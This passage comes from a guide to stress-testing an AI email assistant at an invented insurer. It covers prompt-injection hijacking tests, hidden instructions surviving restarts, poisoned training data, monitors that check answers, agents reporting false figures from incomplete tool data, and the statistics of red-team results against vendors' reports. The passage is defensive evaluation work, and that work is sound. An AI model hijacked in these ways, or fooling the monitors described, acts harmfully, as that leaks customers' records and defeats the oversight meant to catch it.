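The software's own retries can make a surge of mail worse. If the assistant retries each failed request three times, it sends up to four times the traffic while the vendor's service is already under strain. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates temporary request limits, which a later retry can overcome, from hard limits, such as a suspended account, where retrying is pointless. The testers should inject both and check that the assistant stops retrying after a hard limit.

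An agent that keeps calling the same tool can run up costs even without a surge. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected four kinds of fault into the tools of six models. Up to 22.2% of trials, depending on the conditions, then included at least three consecutive calls to one tool. The agents seldom repeated a request exactly, so a safeguard that looks for identical requests would miss most of these loops. A limit on spending per email is more reliable. If the insurer has only a daily limit, an attacker can use it up by ten in the morning and leave genuine customers without service.

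### When the supplier's model fails or changes

Besides the incident of 23 November, IsAIDownNow recorded 23 minutes of errors on 19 November, 32 minutes on 24 November and 16 minutes on 27 November. These incidents affected only one or two named models, so a customer with a different Claude model on standby could probably have switched to it. On 23 November, only a standby model from another vendor, or people who could take over the work, would have helped.

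In all four incidents, the most severe status reported on the site was that some users were having problems. A fallback that starts only when the vendor stops responding completely might not have started in any of them. The insurer's testers should therefore run one test in which a third of requests fail and another in which all of them fail. They should also run the hijacking tests on any standby model, because it may respond differently to the same instructions.

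A silent change of model is harder to notice because answers keep arriving, as they do when Anthropic's service passes a suspicious request to an older model. The insurer can test its alarm by replacing the model in the test copy without telling the people who monitor it. The harmless emails they send every morning under the plan should reveal the change, but comparing individual replies is not enough, because results vary even when nothing is wrong. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The insurer needs a larger set of emails, perhaps 50, and an alarm that sounds when the share of correct answers leaves its usual range.

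### Wrong data that looks right

Agents notice explicit errors more reliably than plausible wrong values. In Kraishan's trials, they treated an explicit error as a problem 91.3% of the time, but a plausible wrong value only 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, so even the 58.8% figure overstates how well they detect wrong values.

Kaynar and colleagues found the same pattern in the answers. When the agent lacked permission to read a file, it reported its failure honestly in 78.1% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete data, 38.3% of runs ended in a false answer. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. The insurer's equivalent would be a policy record missing its list of exclusions. Tests that only take the database offline will therefore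 miss the false answers that incomplete records can cause.

Telling the agent to be careful may not help. Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each result, but detection did not improve. Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. The code checked whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output, and recalculated totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

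An answer copied accurately from an outdated record will pass that check, so the insurer should also check the record itself before the model reads it. For example, the database could supply the date the record was last changed and its number of sections, and ordinary code could send the email to a person if either looks wrong.

### Safeguards that stop working

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, compared software that fails open with software that fails closed. When authorisation was invalid, the software that failed open carried out all 100 unauthorised actions, while the software that failed closed carried out none and was not measurably slower. Failing closed is the better choice for a check on who may receive a customer's record.

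Blocking actions when a safeguard fails causes more disruption if the safeguard breaks often. Xu's most careful set-up did not mark an action as finished until it had saved the evidence, and when Xu made the saving fail, 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved. The insurer could decide that when the log is broken, the assistant must stop sending records but can still send office opening hours. The test then has to confirm that the assistant follows this rule.

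### Why a restart may not be enough

With ordinary software, restoring the last good version often removes the fault. For AI, Megas and colleagues describe failures that are progressively harder to recover from. The simplest need a backup, an update or new passwords. Harder ones need an older version of the software, and the hardest may require retraining the model from scratch.

If a hijacking instruction has reached the insurer's claims notes, restarting the assistant doesn't remove it, and the assistant reads it again at the next claim. An instruction saved in the assistant's memory of earlier conversations would also survive a restart. Restoring a backup helps only if the backup predates the instruction, and it also erases the genuine notes staff have written since the backup was made. To limit that loss, the insurer needs records, kept since before the attack, that show which document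 brought in the instruction and when.

Poisoned training data is harder to recover from because the damage isn't confined to a single file. If the insurer had trained the model further on old letters, it would have to find the bad letters, train again and repeat its tests, which could take weeks. Meanwhile, it could run the vendor's original model, provided it had tested that model too. If the vendor's own model were poisoned, the insurer could only wait for the vendor to fix it or switch to another model.

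For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues recommend testing backups for poisoning and checking restored models and data before declaring service back to normal. The advice also suits the insurer, which can rehearse recovery safely. The testers hide a harmless instruction in the copy's claims notes, such as one to add an unusual word to every reply, and ask the operations team to recover the system. If the word reappears the next day, the recovery procedure has not removed the instruction.

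Restarting can also repeat work. If the assistant crashes after sending an email but before recording that it was sent, it may send the email again. Xu crashed an agent's software or replayed its requests in 200 paired trials. Three simpler set-ups each repeated the action in 117 trials, while the full set-up never did. The full set-up gave each action a number, the receiving system detected repeats, and after a crash the software checked with that system whether the action had taken place. Without this check there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after an action the software could not determine whether the action had taken place.

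With ordinary email, the recipient's server will usually accept the same message twice, so the insurer would have to number messages at its own mail gateway. Xu's full set-up handled only about a seventh as many actions as the simplest one, but he used prepared model responses, so the comparison leaves out the time a model takes to answer. In an assistant that spends up to a minute on each email, the delay would probably be hard to notice.

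### Plans that nobody has rehearsed

Many organisations have never tested their recovery plans. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) summarises a discussion among 36 experts from government, industry, civil society and academia. It describes untested plans, staff who have had no training or have forgotten it, and contact routes that nobody has tried under realistic conditions. In aviation and nuclear safety, by contrast, exercises to test these arrangements are mandatory. The discussion reflects the experience of a small group and is not a survey, but it matches the problems that official bodies are now trying to fix.

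NIST held a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026. In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) separated attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction, and asked whether existing guidance was sufficient for either. More than 400 people took part, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), a notice of the workshop's report. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, whose current revision dates only from April 2025. Other future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, the organisations that deploy models, and users.

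NIST's guidance does not specify which company must investigate if the insurer's assistant starts leaking records after a change at the vendor. The insurer has to settle this in the contract, including a phone number that someone answers at night, and call that number during an exercise.

### The insurer's exercise

In the invented case, management requires that the assistant hand over to staff within 5 minutes of a detected hijacking and that staff be able to handle 40% of normal volume for two days.

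The testers check the handover by hijacking the test copy of the assistant while it is connected to the real alarm and the real duty staff. They time the handover from when the alarm sounds until the assistant can no longer send mail and a claims handler has opened the first transferred email with its history. They separately record the time between the hijacking and the alarm, because a 4-minute handover does little to limit the damage if the alarm sounds three days late.

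Suppose the written plan allows one minute for each of four steps. In the first exercise, the alarm goes to a shared mailbox, where an engineer sees it after 6 minutes. The plan also requires approval from the head of claims, who is on a train. The assistant stops after 19 minutes. The best remedy is probably for software to remove the assistant's permission to send as soon as the alarm sounds, and for people to decide later whether to restore it. False alarms will then interrupt the service, so the insurer has to count those too.

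The insurer can test its staff by sending them 40% of incoming mail for two full days and leaving the rest to the assistant, so that customers hardly notice. The handlers must work without the assistant's summaries and searches. For one morning they should also sort the whole inbox, because in a real outage someone has to choose which 40% to answer.

On paper, 20 handlers can each carry 2% of normal volume, which gives exactly 40%. Suppose four of them turn out to have left the company and three can't log in to the old mail system. The remaining 13 can carry at most 26%, and less if they haven't written a reply unaided for a year. A tabletop discussion might have uncovered the departures but not the expired logins. The insurer could keep the handlers in practice by having each one answer mail without the assistant one day a month, and it needs more than 20 names on the list.

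Even if the exercise succeeds, handling 40% of normal volume for two days leaves 1.2 days' worth of mail unanswered. If the restored assistant can handle 20% more than normal volume, it will need six days to clear that backlog. The two-day limit also has to cover the recovery time measured in the recovery test. If finding a hidden instruction in the claims notes and checking the restored assistant takes four days, the insurer has no tested arrangement for the last two days.

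## How many tests are enough and how certain the result is

Suppose the insurer's testers make all 6,000 hijacking attempts and see no leaks. The plan requires them to compare the threshold with the upper bound on the leak rate, which is the highest rate compatible with the result, rather than with the observed 0%. That bound depends on the number of attempts and how much they differed from one another.

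### When no attack succeeds

If each attempt leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n attempts without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that an assistant exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. A clean run of n attempts gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The insurer's limit of 0.0513% requires about 5,840 clean attempts, and a clean run of 6,000 gives an upper bound of 0.05%.

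If the insurer wants to allow one leak, it has to solve (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 and needs about 9,250 attempts. It must choose between the two designs before testing. If it plans for 5,840 attempts, sees one leak, then continues to 9,250 and accepts the assistant if there is no second leak, an assistant exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A clean run at "95% confidence" means that an assistant that leaks at or above the limit would produce such a run at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the assistant is 95% likely to be safe. The opposite error, denying full release to an assistant that leaks less than the limit allows, is much more common in this design. An assistant that leaks at half the permitted rate has a 79% chance of leaking at least once in 6,000 attempts and so missing full release. To have a 90% chance of a clean run, it would need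 a true rate of about 1 in 57,000.

The 5% is only a convention. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the standard of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the insurer thinks its assistant is equally likely to be at the limit or at half the limit, and considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's formula, it would need about 18,000 clean attempts.

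Kaur also applies the rule of three to public test sets. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, so a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520. The set is therefore large enough to detect failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but far too small to test the insurer's limit.

The usual "plus or minus" formula doesn't work here because it estimates the margin of error from the observed rate. With no leaks observed, it gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant were certain never to leak. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such margins for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The insurer's 6,000 attempts cover only 60 scenarios, so its effective sample size may be smaller than 6,000.

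### Why 6,000 attempts may be worth only 550

All these figures assume independent attempts, but 100 attempts in one scenario share the same claim, entry point and goal. If the assistant treats that kind of repair estimate carefully, it will probably do so all 100 times. The usual correction is the design effect:

> design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of attempts in each scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if attempts in the same scenario are no more alike than attempts in different ones, and 1 if they always end the same way. With m = 100 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. The 6,000 attempts are then equivalent to about 550 independent ones, and a clean run gives an upper bound of about 0.55%. That is more than ten times the insurer's threshold and slightly above the 0.513% limit for release with handler approval, so even a clean run would not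 meet either limit.

An example shows why the correction is so large. Suppose 1 scenario in 195 is weak and leaks in a tenth of attempts, while the others never leak. The average rate is then 0.0513%, exactly the limit, and ρ is about 0.1. The testers will almost certainly see a leak if any of their 60 scenarios is weak, but there is a 73% chance that none is. An assistant at the limit would therefore produce a clean run 73% of the time, whereas the simple formula puts that chance below 5%.

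The table applies the correction to other designs, again with ρ = 0.1.

| Scenarios | Attempts in each | Total attempts | Worth, in independent attempts | Upper bound if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 550 | 0.55% |
| 60 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 595 | 0.50% |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 3,160 | 0.095% |
| 1,110 | 10 | 11,100 | 5,840 | 0.051% |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.050% |

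Adding new scenarios lowers the bound much more than repeating attempts in existing ones. Making ten times as many attempts in the same 60 scenarios barely lowers it, because 60 scenarios can never provide more information than 60/ρ, or 600, independent attempts. Spreading the original 6,000 attempts over 600 scenarios lowers the bound to less than a fifth of its original value.

The assumed correlation of 0.1 may well be too low. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the questions. These were ordinary research questions, not attacks, and rare leaks may behave differently. But at ρ = 0.3, the insurer's 6,000 attempts would be worth only about 195 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 1.5%.

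The insurer can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because a run without leaks contains no information about how leaks cluster. It could measure the correlation for a more frequent event, such as the assistant beginning to follow the hidden instruction, and assume that leaks cluster at least as strongly. Kaur also warns that putting a corrected sample size into a formula meant for independent attempts is only a rough method. A beta-binomial model, which lets the leak rate vary between scenarios, is better. Under both methods, clustering makes a clean run more likely and therefore weaker evidence.

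Writing 1,110 believable claims by hand would take the insurer's team most of a year. A language model can produce variations quickly, but 20 claims that differ only in the customer's name and the make of car are closer to repetitions than to new scenarios. The insurer's 60 scenarios have the same problem to a lesser degree because they all come from one small grid.

Adaptive attacks take many tries to develop, which also conflicts with a design that allows few attempts per scenario. The insurer could first let its attackers use their 100 tries on the 60 scenarios, then freeze the best attacks and run each a few times in several hundred new scenarios. The second run would show how widely those attacks work, though attempts that use the same attack are correlated too.

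Adaptive attempts are a problem for the first run as well. Kaur would count a whole campaign as one trial when each try builds on the last, so the insurer's main run would be 60 trials rather than 6,000. If none succeeds, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign of 100 tries succeeds in a new scenario is 4.9%. The insurer can't compare this figure directly with a limit for single emails.

### NIST AI 800-3 and the two meanings of a success rate

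The two bounds for the clean run, 0.05% and 0.55%, apply to different quantities. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises the institute's February 2026 report AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the larger population of similar questions.

For the insurer, the first would be the average leak rate in its 60 scenarios. Every repetition counts towards that rate, so if each attempt starts afresh, a run with no leaks shows with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.05%. The second would be the leak rate across all the claims in which an attacker might hide an instruction. The board wants to know this second rate, and its upper bound is much higher because the 60 scenarios are only a sample. NIST found the same pattern with language models on a science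 benchmark, where some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not in generalized accuracy.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. These models estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together, and separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST tried the method on results from 22 language models. A group of these models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of questions about reading simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Compared with the fallacy questions, the models answered each table question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. The table set therefore needed fewer repetitions and a greater variety of questions, which the averages alone would not show.

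In NIST's tests, mixed models usually gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data. They don't help when no scenario leaked, because the results then contain no differences in leakage between scenarios to model. The insurer could use a mixed model for the more frequent events, which would also show which tasks and entry points are weakest.

### Several attempts at the same target

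The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts only if every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding. Single attempts in CAISI's hijacking tests succeeded 57% of the time on average. With that average as p, the formula gives a success rate of almost exactly 100% after 25 attempts, but CAISI measured 80%.

Differences in difficulty between the attacker's goals can account for the gap. Suppose each attempt succeeded 71% of the time for four fifths of the goals and never for the rest. The average success rate would be 57% for one attempt and 80% after 25, because by then nearly all the achievable goals would have been reached at least once. CAISI's actual results did not divide this neatly, but this mixture is enough to produce both figures.

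Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single p with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that describes how the chance of success varies between targets. For large k, the share of targets that still resist then shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how many targets are nearly impossible to break. If a share S of targets has fallen after n attempts, the predicted share after k attempts is

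> 1 − (1 − S) × (n/k)^α

Feng and colleagues used a model to predict the result of 1,000 attempts on each target from the first 100. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. As a rough illustration, fitting the same model to CAISI's two averages gives an α of about 0.22 and predicts that 91% of targets would be compromised after 1,000 attempts.

They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first try than a more sophisticated one, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The insurer should therefore report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because a single figure could lead it to fix the wrong weakness.

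The beta model assumes that each attempt on a target is independent of the others, so it suits an attacker who sends many random variations better than one who adapts to the replies. Fitting the model also requires some successful attacks, and the insurer may not have observed any.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Observing a rare failure by sampling directly takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its single most predictable answer to each, but to 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each. Repeating a test is therefore useful when a failure is rare but possible in many scenarios rather than concentrated in a few.

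Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. This method, importance sampling, matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no unsafe version. It samples from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

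Both methods use the model's internals, which the insurer can't access, but the insurer can ask the vendor for such estimates. The estimates would apply only to the exact inputs tested. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures on untested inputs. They measure the probability p that each test query produces a bad output, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts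 were within a factor of ten of the true value.

That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten also spans the insurer's entire middle band between full release and no release. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

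They explain that the line describes only the kinds of input in the test set. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one, and those attacks determined the worst result. They propose training the model until its failures follow the line more closely, which only a developer could do. The insurer can use a high forecast as a warning, but should not treat a low one as evidence of safety.

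### When the scorer is wrong

These calculations assume an exact count of leaks, which an automated scorer may not supply. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless attempts that it correctly passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to correct for both:

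> true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a language model scores whether the insurer's assistant began to follow a hidden instruction, and flags 120 of 6,000 attempts, or 2%. People graded a sample by hand and found that the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%, so roughly half of the 120 flags were false alarms.

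At low rates, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated specificity. If the true specificity were 98.5%, the same calculation would give about 0.6%. Lee and colleagues therefore supply a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the hand-graded sample. For leaks, where the limit is 0.0513%, a specificity of 99% would be too low, because a run with no leaks would still produce about 60 false alarms. Under the insurer's plan, a person therefore reads every reported leak.

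The scorer may also miss some leaks. If it finds only 90% of them, the insurer has to divide its upper bound on the leak rate by 0.9. Even with independent attempts, 6,000 attempts with no detected leaks would then give a bound of 0.055%, just above the limit, and the insurer would need about 6,490. Testing the scorer on planted leaks also involves sampling error. A scorer that finds all 50 planted leaks may still miss nearly 6% of similar ones, by the same reasoning as for a run of attacks with no leaks.

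Scorers that judge harmfulness can be much worse than the one in this example. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people agreed with one automated judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 attack outputs it had flagged as harmful. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless outputs from this collection, did little better than chance. An attack that generates thousands of outputs gives a judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and one such attack fell from first place to last after correction for false alarms. Because people graded only flagged outputs, the audit doesn't show how many harmful ones the first judge missed. Searching for planted strings, as the insurer does, is far easier than judging harm, but the insurer would face the same difficulty if it used a model to score false statements about cover.

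Testers often don't define success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that nobody can measure a judge's accuracy without a clear definition of what it should detect. It also cites a case in which judges often mistook one model's particular way of behaving safely for harm, but rarely made this error with other models.

When the insurer compares two models or tests a new filter, it should grade a separate sample by hand for each version. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a scorer's errors can fail badly if evaluators measure those errors on one model and reuse the figures for another. In one case study, the corrected result ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. The danger is greatest when the scorer's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the correction formula then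 divides by a number close to zero.

### Attacks nobody tried

All these calculations quantify sampling error, the chance variation in which attempts and scenarios the testers ran. They don't cover attacks that nobody tried. Kaur argues formally that a clean result puts an upper bound on the failure rate for inputs like those in the test, but not on the rate in real use unless something links the two.

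In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the weaker attacker broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, which would give an upper bound of about 3% on its success rate. That bound would hold only for that attacker, since the stronger one broke 13% of the scenarios with the same number of queries.

Confidence intervals may do more harm than good in security testing. They come from fields such as polling and medicine, where respondents and patients don't search for cases the study missed, as an attacker would. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) makes a related criticism of average robustness scores, which contain no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. A board that sees a bound of "0.05% at 95% confidence" may also believe the testers have measured something they have only assumed.

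The objection is right about what a good interval can prove, but a bad one is still informative. If the bound is already too high for the attacks the testers tried, better attacks can only make the result worse, so it is unacceptable however clever real attackers are. Without a bound, few readers would notice that a test with no leaks in 520 attempts could not distinguish a safe assistant from one that leaks at ten times the acceptable rate. The insurer should therefore use the interval to reject tests that are too small, and rely on strong attackers and varied scenarios for everything else.

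Readers can check a bound only if they have the counts behind it. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents included the information needed to correct for clustering. When the insurer asks its vendor for attack results, it should ask for the number of scenarios and the number of attempts and successes in each, because it can't recover any of these from a percentage.

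## Reading results against the thresholds and deciding

In this invented case, suppose the insurer's testers finish the hijacking run with 3 leaks in 6,000 attempts, all in the same scenario. The assistant has failed the test for full release, but the observed rate alone doesn't show this because, at 0.05%, it is just under the limit of 0.0513%.

### The order of the decision

The insurer should work through the result in this order:

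1. Check that the test was valid.
2. Compare the upper bound on the leak rate, rather than the observed rate, with the threshold.
3. Look at each of the gravest outcomes separately, and at each scenario that leaked.
4. Choose between release, limited release, repair and refusal.
5. Record which risks remain and who accepted them.

People judge a test's validity differently once they know the result, so validity should be checked first. The developers will probably discover that the test copy had an old email filter if the system fails, but they may never look if it passes. The insurer can avoid this by having someone check the logs and settings before seeing the count.

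*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) distinguishes construct validity, which means that an evaluation measures what it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which means that its results hold in real conditions. The insurer's test would lack construct validity if the scorer couldn't recognise a translated record, and external validity if the test database were much tidier than the real one. If the checker finds a serious fault in the test, the testers should repeat the run whether the assistant passed or failed. They still have to investigate any leak that a person has confirmed, because a faulty test can expose a real weakness.

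For the fourth step, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Repair and limited release both mitigate the risk, and refusal avoids it. An insurer could also transfer the risk through a cyber policy, but that would only pay for the clean-up and wouldn't recover stolen medical reports.

### What three leaks in 6,000 attempts mean

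If the attempts were independent, three leaks in 6,000 would give a 95% upper bound on the leak rate of about 0.13%, or two and a half times the limit. At that rate, with 1,000 attack emails a year and later safeguards that miss a tenth of hijacked actions, the insurer would have a 12% chance of a breach each year, compared with the 5% the board accepted.

The product manager can fairly reply that 0.05% is the best single estimate and is under the limit. But an assistant that leaked in 0.1% of attempts, almost twice the permitted rate, would still produce three or fewer leaks in about 15% of such runs, so the result is weaker evidence than the board asked for.

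The average also hides where the leaks happened. In the weak scenario, 3 of 100 attempts succeeded. If attackers learned to send only that kind of email, the attack success rate would be about 3%, and the chance of a breach in a year would be 95%. The plan requires fixing and retesting any scenario with more than one leak, so the insurer would have to fix this one even if the overall bound had been low enough.

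The attackers broke 1 of the 60 scenarios. The upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that 100 tries would break is about 7.7%. The insurer can't compare this figure with its limit for single emails, but it is a warning that some untested claims may have a similar weakness.

Even if the weak scenario is fixed, its 100 attempts have to stay in the original count, because dropping them would remove a scenario from the sample for having leaked. The other 5,900 attempts produced no leaks and would alone give an upper bound of 0.0508%, just inside the limit. After any fix, the insurer also has to start a new count that includes some scenarios the developers haven't seen.

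### Whether a limited release would be acceptable

The plan allows a release with handler approval if the upper bound is at most 0.513%. Both this limit and the result of 0.13% are doubtful, though the result seems well below the limit.

The 0.13% bound assumes that attempts are independent. The results suggest a correlation of about 0.02 within scenarios, which would make the 6,000 attempts equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones with a single leak and raise the bound to about 0.24%. That would still qualify. But one weak scenario is a very poor basis for estimating a correlation, and at the 0.1 the insurer assumed earlier, the bound would exceed 0.513% even with no leaks.

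The 0.513% limit assumes that later safeguards miss only one hijacked action in 100 (q = 0.01). Handlers may do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Each tester met one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check, and paid testers have less at stake than handlers with real customers. Still, handlers would have to do far better than these testers to miss only one in 100.

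A tighter restriction on recipients looks more promising. The mail gateway could release a customer's details only to the address on file, and strip anything that loads from an outside server. This might cut q from 0.1 to 0.01 and so raise the permitted attack success rate to about 0.51%. But the lower q would have to be tested separately. By the same calculation as for leaks, about 299 trials without a miss would show with 95% confidence that q is at most 1%.

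In each trial, the testers would give the gateway a message like one a hijacked assistant might send. A rule in ordinary software treats identical messages the same way, so 299 copies of one message would count as a single trial. The messages should vary in where they put the stolen details (the copy line, an attachment, encoded text, a link) and should include the three real leaks. The tighter rule counts towards q only if the testers leave it out of the tested copy.

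The sensible decision is therefore to refuse full release, repair the weak scenario and run the test again. If the new bound is at most 0.513% and the gateway passes its trials, the insurer could allow a limited release. The board made handler approval the condition for that release, so its representative would have to sign off on any switch to the recipient rule. Until then, the assistant can draft replies for staff to send and answer questions that need no customer records.

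Several doubts would remain even then. Nobody knows how many attack emails will come, a stronger attacker might break more scenarios, and an email written well enough to hijack the assistant may also be more likely than average to get past the gateway. The board's representative could reasonably either accept these doubts for three months, with a daily limit on outgoing records, or refuse, and more arithmetic won't settle the choice.

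### Who decides and who can stop a release

The insurer needs at least three people for this decision. The test lead reports what happened. The system owner, here the head of customer service, runs the assistant and wants its benefits. The risk acceptor, here the board's representative, decides whether the insurer can accept the remaining risk.

A test lead who was also responsible for accepting the risk would have a reason to make the test easier to avoid an awkward result. A system owner with that responsibility might earn a bonus from the launch, while customers would bear most of the harm. NIST partly addresses these conflicts of interest in Measure 1.3, which asks for assessors who are independent or were not front-line developers of the system.

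Many companies let the system owner accept the risk, on the grounds that nobody else understands what a delay would cost. They have a point, since someone who gains nothing from the assistant can always avoid risk by refusing to release it. The person who accepts the risk should therefore be accountable for both the insurer's profits and its breaches, which usually means someone senior. The system owner should argue for release to that person in writing.

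Stopping the assistant should take less authority than releasing it, because an unnecessary stop wastes some hours of handlers' time, while a leak is permanent. The test lead can block a release by declaring the test invalid, the risk acceptor can refuse it, and the system owner can withdraw it, but none of them can release the assistant alone. After launch, the engineer on duty should be able to switch the assistant off at any hour without calling anyone, but should need the risk acceptor's agreement to switch it back on.

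The risk acceptance fits on a page. It should state the risk in plain words, the result and its threshold, the conditions of release, an expiry date and one person's name. If a committee accepts the risk without naming anyone, it will be hard to find out a year later what each member believed.

### Reading a supplier's report

The insurer will also receive results from companies trying to sell to it, and the same Anthropic page has a good example. In auto mode, Claude Code runs commands without asking the user, and a classifier blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test this mode for hijacking, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

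| What to look for | In the auto mode test | What the insurer must test locally |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Claude Code 2.1.205, with a rival, OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5 | The version it will run |
| Configuration | Auto mode on, with a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built | Its own filters, tools and permissions |
| Attacker's effort | 72 scenarios, ten attempts at each, with attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacks adapted to its assistant |
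| What was left out | Safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and attacks optimised against the models in the test | Its email and claims notes as entry points |

Zero successes in 720 independent attempts gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the attack success rate, which is eight times the insurer's limit. If each scenario is counted as a single trial, the bound is about 4%. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

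The attacks hardly ever worked on the Claude models even without auto mode. Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% with the safeguards off, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. A fall from two to none could easily be luck, so this test provides almost no evidence that auto mode adds protection against hijacking. To measure that, the testers would have needed attacks that often succeeded against the unprotected models.

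The comparison with OpenAI's product also went out of date quickly. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic review on, but Anthropic notes in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of that review the week before, which could change the results. Anthropic deserves credit for the footnote, since a buyer who saw only the chart would not have known about the new version.

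A result can also change with the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers had broken through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. The Decoder reports no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that result is for Anthropic's own software, which an insurer would not have if it connected the model to its own mail system.

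Marks suggests asking whether the results in any vendor's report apply to the buyer's intended use of the AI. Most published attack rates are weak evidence about the insurer's assistant.

### Tested systems that researchers later broke

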